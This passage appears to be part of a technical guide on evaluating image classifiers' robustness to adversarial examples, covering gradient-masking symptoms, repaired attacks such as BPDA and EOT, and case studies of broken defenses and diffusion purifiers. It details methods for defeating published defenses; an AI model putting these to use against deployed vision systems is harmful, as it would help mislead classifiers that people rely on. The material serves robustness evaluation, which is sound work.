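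Small differences can also arise by chance. Gomes trained a classifier with PGD examples at 16/255, and its accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 38% under PGD and 36% under SPSA, which formally violates the expected ordering. But the SPSA figures are all whole percentages and the PGD figures are multiples of half a percent, which suggests samples of about 100 images for SPSA and 200 for PGD. With 100 images, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap. At 16/255 the ordering was normal, with 23% under PGD and 30% under SPSA, and Gomes does not classify this model as masking its gradients.

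### Comparing image by image

Running both attacks on the same images and keeping the result for each image removes the sampling problem. It can also expose failures that the averages conceal. Suppose PGD leaves 550 of the 1,000 images correctly classified and a black-box attack leaves 600. PGD looks stronger, as it should, but the individual results could be these:

| | PGD breaks the image | PGD misses it | Total |
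|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack breaks it | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Black-box attack misses it | 110 | 490 | 600 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The black-box attack found adversarial examples for 60 images on which PGD found none. Together the attacks broke 510 images, so at most 490 are robust, and the developers' 50% claim is false. An evaluator who compared only the overall figures, 55% and 60%, would have recorded the white-box attack as stronger and removed the doubt.

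Rerunning PGD on the 60 images with more restarts or more steps can also help identify the cause. If PGD then breaks them, the first search was too short. If it still fails on most of them after a much longer search, masked gradients become the more likely explanation. Per-image results are also useful for comparing PGD with FGSM, because PGD can have the better average even when FGSM alone broke some of the images.

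### Removing the distortion bound

Without a bound on the perturbation, every image has an adversarial example, so PGD should succeed on all of them. This is the only test for which the evaluator knows the correct result in advance.

The evaluator should keep PGD's loss and method unchanged, remove only the projection back into the allowed range, and then recheck the step size and number of steps. Twenty steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 40/255, so the run is still bounded in practice, and its failure may have nothing to do with the gradients. Crossing the full scale from 0 to 1 at that step size takes 128 steps.

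The unbounded test also has to use the same attack that the assurance argument relies on. Boenisch and colleagues ran this test on their three suspect models with Carlini and Wagner's attack instead of PGD, and it succeeded on every image. For one model, several of the altered images were entirely black. PGD had plateaued on the same models, and neither more steps nor a larger ε changed that. The success of the Carlini and Wagner attack shows that its own search worked, but does not resolve the doubt about PGD.

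### Random sampling

Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within ε of an image. If any of them fools the classifier and PGD found no adversarial example, the doubt about gradient masking remains. If random sampling can find adversarial examples, an attack that follows useful gradients should find them easily.

A sample that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If adversarial examples fill a share p of the allowed range, the chance that N independent draws all miss them is

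(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

With N = 100,000, this chance is 5% when p is 3 in 100,000. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that adversarial examples fill less than about 0.003% of the range around that image. But the range has 3,072 dimensions, and the adversarial examples that PGD finds on ordinary models may occupy a far smaller share of it.

The sample should come from the same range that PGD searches, including the limits on valid pixel values. Only the 550 images that PGD failed to break need testing, which still takes 55 million classifications.

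A classifier that makes random choices can produce a false alarm. If it mislabels an unaltered photograph once in 1,000 evaluations, 100,000 draws will yield about 100 errors by chance. The remedy is to classify each apparent success again. Athalye and colleagues applied a strict version of this check to two randomised defenses, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the same altered image ten times out of ten.

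### Raising ε

True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, and Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger ε to produce clearly more successful attacks. To test this, the evaluator runs the same attack on the same images at a series of bounds, increasing the step size or the number of steps along with ε. If both stay fixed, PGD may not be able to move far enough to use the larger bound. A flat curve is not a symptom if the attack already breaks every image.

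Gomes's results for two published defenses show the difference. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under PGD fell from 65% to 37%. The accuracy of another, trained with Adversarial Interpolation, fell only from 73.5% to 70%, and was still 4% with no bound on the perturbation. AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, reduced the second classifier's accuracy to 39% at 8/255, so PGD had overstated its robust accuracy by at least 34 percentage points.

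### Repairing the attack

A symptom shows that an attack is failing, not that the model is weak, so the evaluator then repairs the attack and reruns it on the same images.

Pintor and colleagues turned this into a procedure with six indicators. Most are measured within a single attack run rather than by comparing it with another attack. Only the sixth is one of the five tests above.

| Indicator | When it applies to an image | Repair |
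|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Substitute a usable derivative |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, the loss differs by an average of at least 10% from its value at the image | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The run passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
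| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps supplied at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the simplified model used to build it, but not the real one | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no distortion bound | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since a fault there would make the run useless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three, makes any repairs needed, and reruns the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator tries the unconstrained attack on ten images. The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone to understand the defense, and Pintor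 and colleagues say they are hard to automate.

They tried the procedure on seven defenses, using 100 test images for each, with ε at 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.5 for handwritten digits.

| Defense | Accuracy before repair | After repair | Problems in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
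| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

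The indicators raised no alarms on the two comparison models, an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one. PGD reduced the first to 0% accuracy and the second to 48%. The 9% accuracy for k-Winners-Take-All may still be too high, since two of the indicators remained active on some images after the repairs.

Most of the seven were defenses whose published evaluations other researchers had already overturned. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators would have caught known mistakes. It gives much less idea of how often they flag a sound evaluation, because only two models were controls.

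Pintor and colleagues then ran two versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, on six further models that had held up well in earlier evaluations. They call all six evaluations unreliable because, with no bound, both versions failed on some of the ten sampled images for every model. They did not repair these attacks, so it is unclear whether repaired versions would have lowered the measured accuracies, mostly between 47% and 65%, a great deal or hardly at all.

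One of the six was a classifier that Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images. Auto-PGD without a bound failed on three or four of the ten images tested, depending on the loss. Gomes tested a classifier from the same work using ordinary PGD without a bound, and accuracy fell to 0%. The two results are compatible if one implementation of the attack works without a bound and the other doesn't. A developer can't rely on someone else's test result for the same model, and has to test the attack used in the argument.

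### Masking as a matter of degree

The five tests mostly give yes-or-no answers, and Gomes wanted a quantity for comparing models. Gomes tried five measures and recommended two. The first is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which FGSM and PGD change an image. A value near 1 means that the gradient at the original image already points roughly where PGD ends up, while a value near 0 means that it gives little indication of where PGD ends up. The second, PGD collinearity, makes the same comparison between consecutive iterations of PGD.

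At 8/255, nine of the eleven published defenses had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.77 on the first measure. The other two, Adversarial Interpolation and a similar method called Feature Scatter, scored 0.45 and 0.48. These were also the two for which AutoAttack found far more adversarial examples than PGD did. Feature Scatter kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67% under SPSA, but only 39% under AutoAttack. Its low cosine was a sign of this weakness, which the half-point difference between PGD and SPSA would barely have suggested.

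A low score does not by itself show that PGD fails. The classifier trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 scored 0.07, nearly the same as an undefended network that PGD broke on every image (0.06). In both cases the loss curves sharply near the image, but PGD still succeeds. Gomes also notes that scores depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs to compare them with those of a trustworthy robust model of the same design. In an assurance argument, the measure is better for choosing which models to examine further than for removing a doubt.

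### Zero gradients in ballot readers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found masked gradients in ordinary classifiers with no defense, whereas Athalye and colleagues had looked for them in models built to resist attack. The classifiers labelled bubbles on scanned ballots as filled in or blank. The researchers trained six kinds of model on greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, once with only clearly filled or blank bubbles and once with artificial borderline marks as well.

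For a ResNet-20 network trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 test bubbles. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the pixels unchanged.

The zeros came from the arithmetic. A classifier with two classes produces two raw scores, or logits, z₁ and z₂, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

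p₂ = e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

For cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is (1, 0) if the first class is correct. Mahmood and colleagues examined one borderline mark with logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The true probability of the second class, p₂, is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 10⁻³⁸, and p₂ came out as zero. The computed probabilities were therefore exactly (1, 0), so p − y and every gradient computed from it were zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 had a p₂ of about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to give a usable gradient.

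The network was so confident that its number format rounded the gradients to zero. Starting PGD from a random point may help, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients can recur after the first step. They fixed the problem by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, z₂ − z₁, which needs no exponentials. They adapted this loss from the difference of logits ratio, which requires at least three classes. The table gives accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the model had classified correctly.

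| Model and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
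| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Linear model, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker may turn any image into any other, so the last column is the unbounded test. Both ResNet-20 networks fail it under cross-entropy. The first network's measured accuracy also rises as ε grows from 4/255 to 16/255, which is impossible for true robust accuracy.

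After the repair, the two networks turn out to be very different. The one trained with borderline marks had no robustness at 4/255. The one trained on clear bubbles withstood the repaired attack on all 1,000 images at 8/255, exactly as the broken attack had suggested. Anyone who had treated the symptom as proof of a weak model would have been right about the first network and, as far as the repaired attack can tell, wrong about the second. (The second network is no use for counting votes, since it was less than 80% accurate once the test included borderline marks.)

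The linear model gives a false alarm because its accuracy curve is flat, like a masked model's. Accuracy stays at about 50% from 4/255 to 32/255 because the attack makes every blank bubble look marked at 4/255 but needs a much larger change to make a marked bubble look blank. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and Mahmood and colleagues found no zero gradients when they attacked it on ordinary bubbles. Plotting the two classes separately would show a steep drop for each.

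Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers, but Boenisch and colleagues had described something close to it four years earlier. Their models used differential privacy, a training method that clips gradients and adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Although this method is not designed to resist attacks, some settings left most of the model's gradients at zero and the rest extremely large.

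The arithmetic problem also occurs outside ballots. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute errors in cross-entropy gradients both to rounding and to numbers too small to store. The size of the error depends on the gap between the two largest logits. An earlier remedy divided all the logits by this gap before computing the loss, and Yu and colleagues derive a scaling factor that minimises the worst-case error. In their experiments on handwritten digits and two collections of colour photographs, their attack was stronger than attacks using cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio. A developer therefore has reason to run the symptom tests even on a classifier with no defense and no unusual components.

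### What Auto-ART automates

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a software framework that checks for gradient masking before it starts an expensive series of attacks. It uses three signals:

- the average size of the gradient exceeds 0.1;
- white-box and black-box results differ by more than 0.15;
- the gradient's sensitivity to small random noise exceeds 0.1.

The framework checks for three signals. One is an automated version of the symptom test that compares black-box and white-box attacks, and the other two measure the gradients directly. If at least two signals are present, the framework flags the model, marks the result as unreliable and changes the mix of attacks that follow.

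Talluri reports that the full check detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients (92%). The rate fell to 67% without the gradient-size signal and to 83% without the black-box comparison. These rates probably overstate how well the check detects masking, because Talluri chose the gradient-size threshold to detect at least 92% of the same 12 configurations.

The threshold may not carry over to other code. Talluri measured an average gradient size of 0.14 for a classifier called Wong2020Fast and flagged it. Gomes got 0.011 for a classifier of the same name, perhaps because the two programs scale the loss or the inputs differently. Gomes also found the attacks on it in the expected order, with 55% accuracy under FGSM, 49.5% under PGD, 60% under SPSA and 0% without a bound. Talluri's flag may therefore be a false alarm.

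The gradient-size signal also looks for gradients that are too large, whereas the ballot readers had gradients that were too small. If a model's gradients are all exactly zero, this signal is absent, and the framework would flag the model only if both of the other signals were present. Noise too small to move the model out of its saturated region would leave the gradients at zero, so the third signal would also be absent and the framework would not flag the model. The simplest safeguard for such a model is the first of Pintor and colleagues' indicators, which counts the attack as failed if the gradient is zero on even one sampled image.

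## Eliminating defeaters with attacks matched to the defense

A zero gradient shows that PGD is failing, but the evaluator still has to find the cause and build an attack that gets past it. Reading the defense is usually the quickest way to start. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues began each of the thirteen evaluations in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) with the defense's paper and source code, and they often learned more from what the code did than from the theory behind it. One defense ended by computing log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this operation was enough to break the defense.

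An evaluator can trace an image through the code, from input to loss, looking for non-differentiable steps (such as rounding, sorting or thresholding), random choices and long iterated computations. Athalye and colleagues developed an attack for each. If the matching attack breaks no further images, and the evaluator can show that the attack was working, the evaluator can eliminate the corresponding defeater.

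### Non-differentiable steps

Many defenses clean up an image before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). When g rounds the pixel values, most small changes to x leave g(x) unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this. Software computes a gradient in two passes, a forward pass that evaluates the model and a backward pass that multiplies together the derivatives of its steps. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome step with a similar one that has a usable derivative. When g(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

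∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u) at u = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.52, 0.48), and g rounds each value to the nearest tenth. The classifier outputs "cat", the correct label, when the score s(u) = 2u₁ − u₂ − 0.35 is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.08, in steps of 0.04.

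| Step | x | g(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.15 |

Ordinary PGD gets a gradient of zero, so it never leaves the first row. BPDA gets (2, −1), so it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. After the first step, both pixels still round to 0.5, so the classifier's output doesn't change. The second step moves both pixels across a rounding boundary, and the classifier makes an error.

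BPDA can also use a replacement other than the identity. Thermometer encoding switches each of its output digits abruptly from 0 to 1 as a pixel gets brighter, and Athalye and colleagues replaced the switch with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, the defense had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% under BPDA. When they used the ramp on the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker.

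A BPDA replacement that doesn't resemble the original step gives poor gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), simple filters and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the identity function works well as their replacement. Diffusion-based purifiers alter even clean images considerably, and BPDA with the identity is much less effective against them. If that attack fails against such a purifier, the failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

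### Randomness

A defense that randomly resizes the image or drops neurons computes a slightly different function each time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average of these functions. If t is the random transformation and t₁, …, tₙ are n draws of it, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker computes a fresh average gradient at every step of PGD, and with too few draws that average often has the wrong sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in 40% of draws and −1 in the other 60%. Its average is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 60% of the time. An average over 10 draws has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, and an average over 100 draws less than 0.1% of the time.

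For example, stochastic activation pruning randomly drops neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, fixed a separate numerical problem, and reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defense randomly resized and padded the image. Its designers had attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the resulting adversarial examples worked only on those patterns. Applying expectation over transformation (EOT) over the whole distribution of patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

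Randomness can also help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits an image 20 times has a 64% chance of success. For a randomised model, the robustness claim should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

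### Long iterated computations

The derivative of a repeated computation is a product with one factor for each round. Over 50 rounds, a factor of 0.5 per round shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, while a factor of 1.5 makes it more than 600 million times larger.

Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop by changing what the attacker searches over. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that

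g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The cleaning step g leaves each image h(z) unchanged, so the attacker can ignore g and follow the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z.

Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest one that a trained generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used the generator as h and found adversarial examples among its outputs. A perfect Defense-GAN would pass these examples to the classifier unchanged, but the actual search for the closest image is imperfect and altered them enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. They had refuted the principle behind the defense, but the upper bound they measured on its robust accuracy was still 55%.

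### The ICLR 2018 defenses

These attacks produced most of the results in the study of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Defense | Data and bound | Obstacle | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Discrete encoding | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (root mean square) | Non-differentiable and random steps | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
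| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Detector of unusual inputs | High-confidence examples made on the undefended model | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Long computation | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (root mean square) | Long computation | BPDA | 55% |
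| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

The first seven defenses are the ones that rely on obfuscated gradients, and Defense-GAN is the one that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defense alone, without the adversarial training that its designers proposed adding. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

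The designers of two broken defenses had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. The designers of random resizing called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible, and PixelDefend's designers cited vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues reply that a defense doesn't become more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. In an assurance argument, the claim that an attack would take too much computation explains why a defeater has not been eliminated.

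Adversarial training has lasted better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, although it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Attacks that need no usable gradient

BPDA, EOT and reparameterization all require the evaluator to have correctly identified what obstructs gradient-based attacks. Other attacks can succeed without that diagnosis, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying several of them, mainly to check for gradient masking.

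A **transfer attack** uses adversarial examples built on a substitute model. The substitute should be as similar to the target as possible and should misclassify the examples with high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The developers' claim of 50% is at that limit.

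A **score-based attack** uses the model's confidence in each class, often to estimate a gradient from nearby points. In the two-pixel example, moving the first pixel up and down by 0.01 leaves the score at 0.15, so the estimated gradient is zero. Moving it by 0.04 produces scores of 0.35 and 0.15, which gives an estimate of 2.5. The bare classifier's gradient is 2, so this estimate has the right sign and nearly the right size.

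A **decision-based attack** uses only the model's final label. The boundary attack moves along the border between two labels, getting closer to the original image. It needs many more queries, but a defense has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident.

k-Winners-Take-All is a defense designed to make gradients useless. Each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so changing the input by less than 0.1% can make the loss jump. PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then used the idea behind score-based attacks, smoothing out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. The plain version of the defense fell from a claimed 13.1% accuracy to 0%, and the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. The designers had relied on transfer attacks for their black-box tests.

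Gradient-free attacks can also fail. A model that reports only coarse confidence values can defeat a score-based attack. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common reason existing gradient-free attacks fail, so an evaluator of a randomised model should rely more on EOT.

### Changing the loss

An attack can also have good gradients but optimise the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that always found the maximum might not find an adversarial example.

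Their clearest case is a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much. The detector catches PGD's examples because the classifier is abnormally confident about them. Attacks that minimize the change to the image have the opposite problem, since their examples lie close to the border between two classes, where noise easily flips the label. The designers had combined PGD with EOT to deal with the noise, but the detector still caught most attacks because PGD's loss continued to reward excessive confidence.

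Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z gives the logits. The altered image then looks to the detector like a normal member of the wrong class. The detector caught 17% of these examples in one configuration and 10% in another. When Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to this new loss, it caught none. The designers' evaluation had included EOT, so an argument that merely listed the attacks tried would have counted the doubt about randomness as removed. (Privacy research has the same problem: Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, recovered 1.16 to 6.59 times as many recognisable training faces after changing an attack's loss and step size.)

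### What to record before removing a defeater

Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, using only well-known techniques. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and run it against their own defense without rethinking it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

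An evaluator therefore needs more than the name of an attack to remove a defeater such as "Unless an attack that averages over the model's randomness breaks more images." The conditions below, taken largely from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, describe what the record should contain before the evaluator removes this defeater.

| Condition | What to record | Doubt if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
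| The attack was adapted to this defense | Each component that could disturb the attack, the change made for it, and the reason for the choice of loss | The attack ignored part of the defense |
| The attack converged | Success rate at each number of steps, including twice the final number | The search stopped too early |
| It works on a control model known to be breakable | How the evaluator built the control, and how often the attack succeeded on it | The attack or its code is faulty |
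| More compute does not change the result | Results with more restarts, random draws or queries | A patient attacker would succeed |

The second and fourth conditions are easy to confuse. A run of PGD can converge, meaning that further steps bring no gain, even though a new run from another starting point would succeed. Tramèr and colleagues criticised the evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All for using only 20 to 40 steps and for not repeating runs. They say repeated runs often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

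Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defenses probably satisfy every item on their checklist, while some of the strongest known defenses do not. Meeting the four conditions removes the doubt about only one class of attack, so another kind may still succeed.

### Controls with planted adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues suggest several controls. The evaluator can run the attack on a similar undefended model, on another defense that researchers have already broken, or on a model built to be vulnerable. For a randomized defense, the evaluator can fix the random draws and check that the attack then succeeds. An attack that works on an ordinary network may still fail on the defended one, so the best control is as close as possible to the model the assurance argument covers.

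Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a control out of the defended model itself. For each test image, their "binarization test" has four steps:

1. Keep every layer of the defended model except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the allowed range around the image, and others at its edge, exactly ε away.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points without error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
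4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new model.

The new model gives the original image the "inner" label, so every edge point is an adversarial example, and an attack that finds none has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on 95% of images. They also try a similar number of random points, because a test that random guessing can pass can't establish whether the attack works.

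Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. One attack found planted examples for only 4% of images. Its code let some of the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, which altered the model. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found planted examples for every image, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. In another evaluation, the attack had not targeted the defense's detector. An attack that targeted both the detector and the classifier reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

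The test score gives a rough estimate of the chance that the attack finds nothing on a vulnerable image, which is the denominator in Good's weight of evidence. For an attack that misses 96% of planted examples, the ratio is 1/0.96, or 1.04. For one at the pass mark, which misses 5%, it is 1/0.05, or 20. These ratios assume that planted examples are as hard to find as natural ones. That assumption needs its own justification, because the evaluator can make planted examples harder or easier to find by changing how the new layer is trained.

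Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label instead of moving the image away from its true label, so it sometimes corrected the model when the model was already wrong. The test could not expose this mistake because the new model's initial prediction is always correct. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy.

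Conversely, four improved attacks broke the defenses they targeted and still failed the test.

### Compression as a defense

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show in *Keep It Real* how much depends on these conditions. They compressed and reconstructed ImageNet photographs before passing them to a ResNet50 classifier. Some of their compression models stay close to the original pixels, while others produce more realistic images by filling in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 after ten steps of PGD. The last two columns use BPDA, first with the identity and then with a U-Net trained to imitate the compression model.

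| Compression model | No attack | True gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR (high realism) | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior appeared almost perfectly robust but was not robust at all. Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random noise and confirmed that the gradients had caused the misleading result. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.18% with the true gradient and 78.74% with the noise, so the true gradient was no better than a random direction.

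CRDR at high realism held up much better. Räber and colleagues also attacked it with gradients from the same model at other realism settings, which reduced its accuracy to 21.18%. They conclude that its robustness does not come from gradient masking. The first condition is reasonably well met, since they tried several attacks adapted to compression. Hyperprior also serves as a control of sorts, because it shows that their U-Net attack can succeed against a compression model with useless gradients.

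PGD with the true gradient had not converged against CRDR after 400 steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, it left CRDR with 24.36% accuracy after 10 steps, 10.86% after 50, 8.86% after 100, 7.46% after 200 and 6.46% after 400. An argument based on the 10-step result would have put the upper bound on robust accuracy nearly four times as high as the 400-step result does, and other attacks might lower accuracy further with 400 steps.

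Realism does seem to make the attack harder, because the low-realism version of CRDR fell further, to 1.52%. That comparison supports the paper's main point about realism, but not a claim that a fifth of images are robust at 8/255.

### Wrong gradients in diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers add random noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, using a network trained on natural images. Computing an exact gradient through all the steps can require an impractical amount of memory. Lee and Kim (2023) report in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that most designers of purifiers therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack available.

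The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *ADBM* (2024) explains that this evaluation used an approximate gradient that later researchers found to be flawed. A better approximation was still incomplete, and an evaluation that computed the full gradient used too few steps or random draws.

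Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that even the "exact" gradients in earlier work were often wrong. To save memory, the attack code stores only some intermediate images and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. A rounding difference could make the recomputation run the denoising network at slightly different time steps from the original pass. Some purifiers also use the input image for guidance at every step, and the code left out this guidance's contribution to the gradient.

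Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and repeated the attacks at ε = 8/255 on 256 images. With the usual single purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in earlier work. They then counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications led to a misclassification. By that standard, the published attack DiffAttack had left DiffPure with 33.79% accuracy and GDMP, a guided purifier, with 37.7%. The same attack with corrected gradients left them with 15.63% and 3.91%.

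The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Its gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default, so the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient to follow. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 2.73% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as a success for the attacker. Part of that fall comes from the stricter scoring, since accuracy was 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over the purified copies.

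Like other bugs in attack code, these errors undermine the evidence. They were in the attack, so inspecting only the purifier would not have caught them, but a control with planted adversarial examples might have.

A bug can also prompt researchers to adapt the attack in the wrong way. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that EOT's averaging gives poor gradients for diffusion purifiers, and designed an attack that concentrates on the most vulnerable random draws. Kassis and colleagues tested this attack with corrected gradients and majority voting. They found that it did about as well as the standard attack against DiffPure but worse against GDMP, where it left 25.39% accuracy and the standard attack left 16.8%. By their account, standard EOT was adequate once the code was correct.

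An evaluator can also examine the randomness by telling the attacker the random draws in advance. Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* and found that the purifiers did little to remove adversarial changes. Most of the protection came from the attacker not knowing the draws. This result shows that the evaluation depends heavily on how well the attack handles randomness, and therefore on the number of draws. It does not refute a robustness claim, because the usual white-box rules let the defender keep fresh randomness secret.

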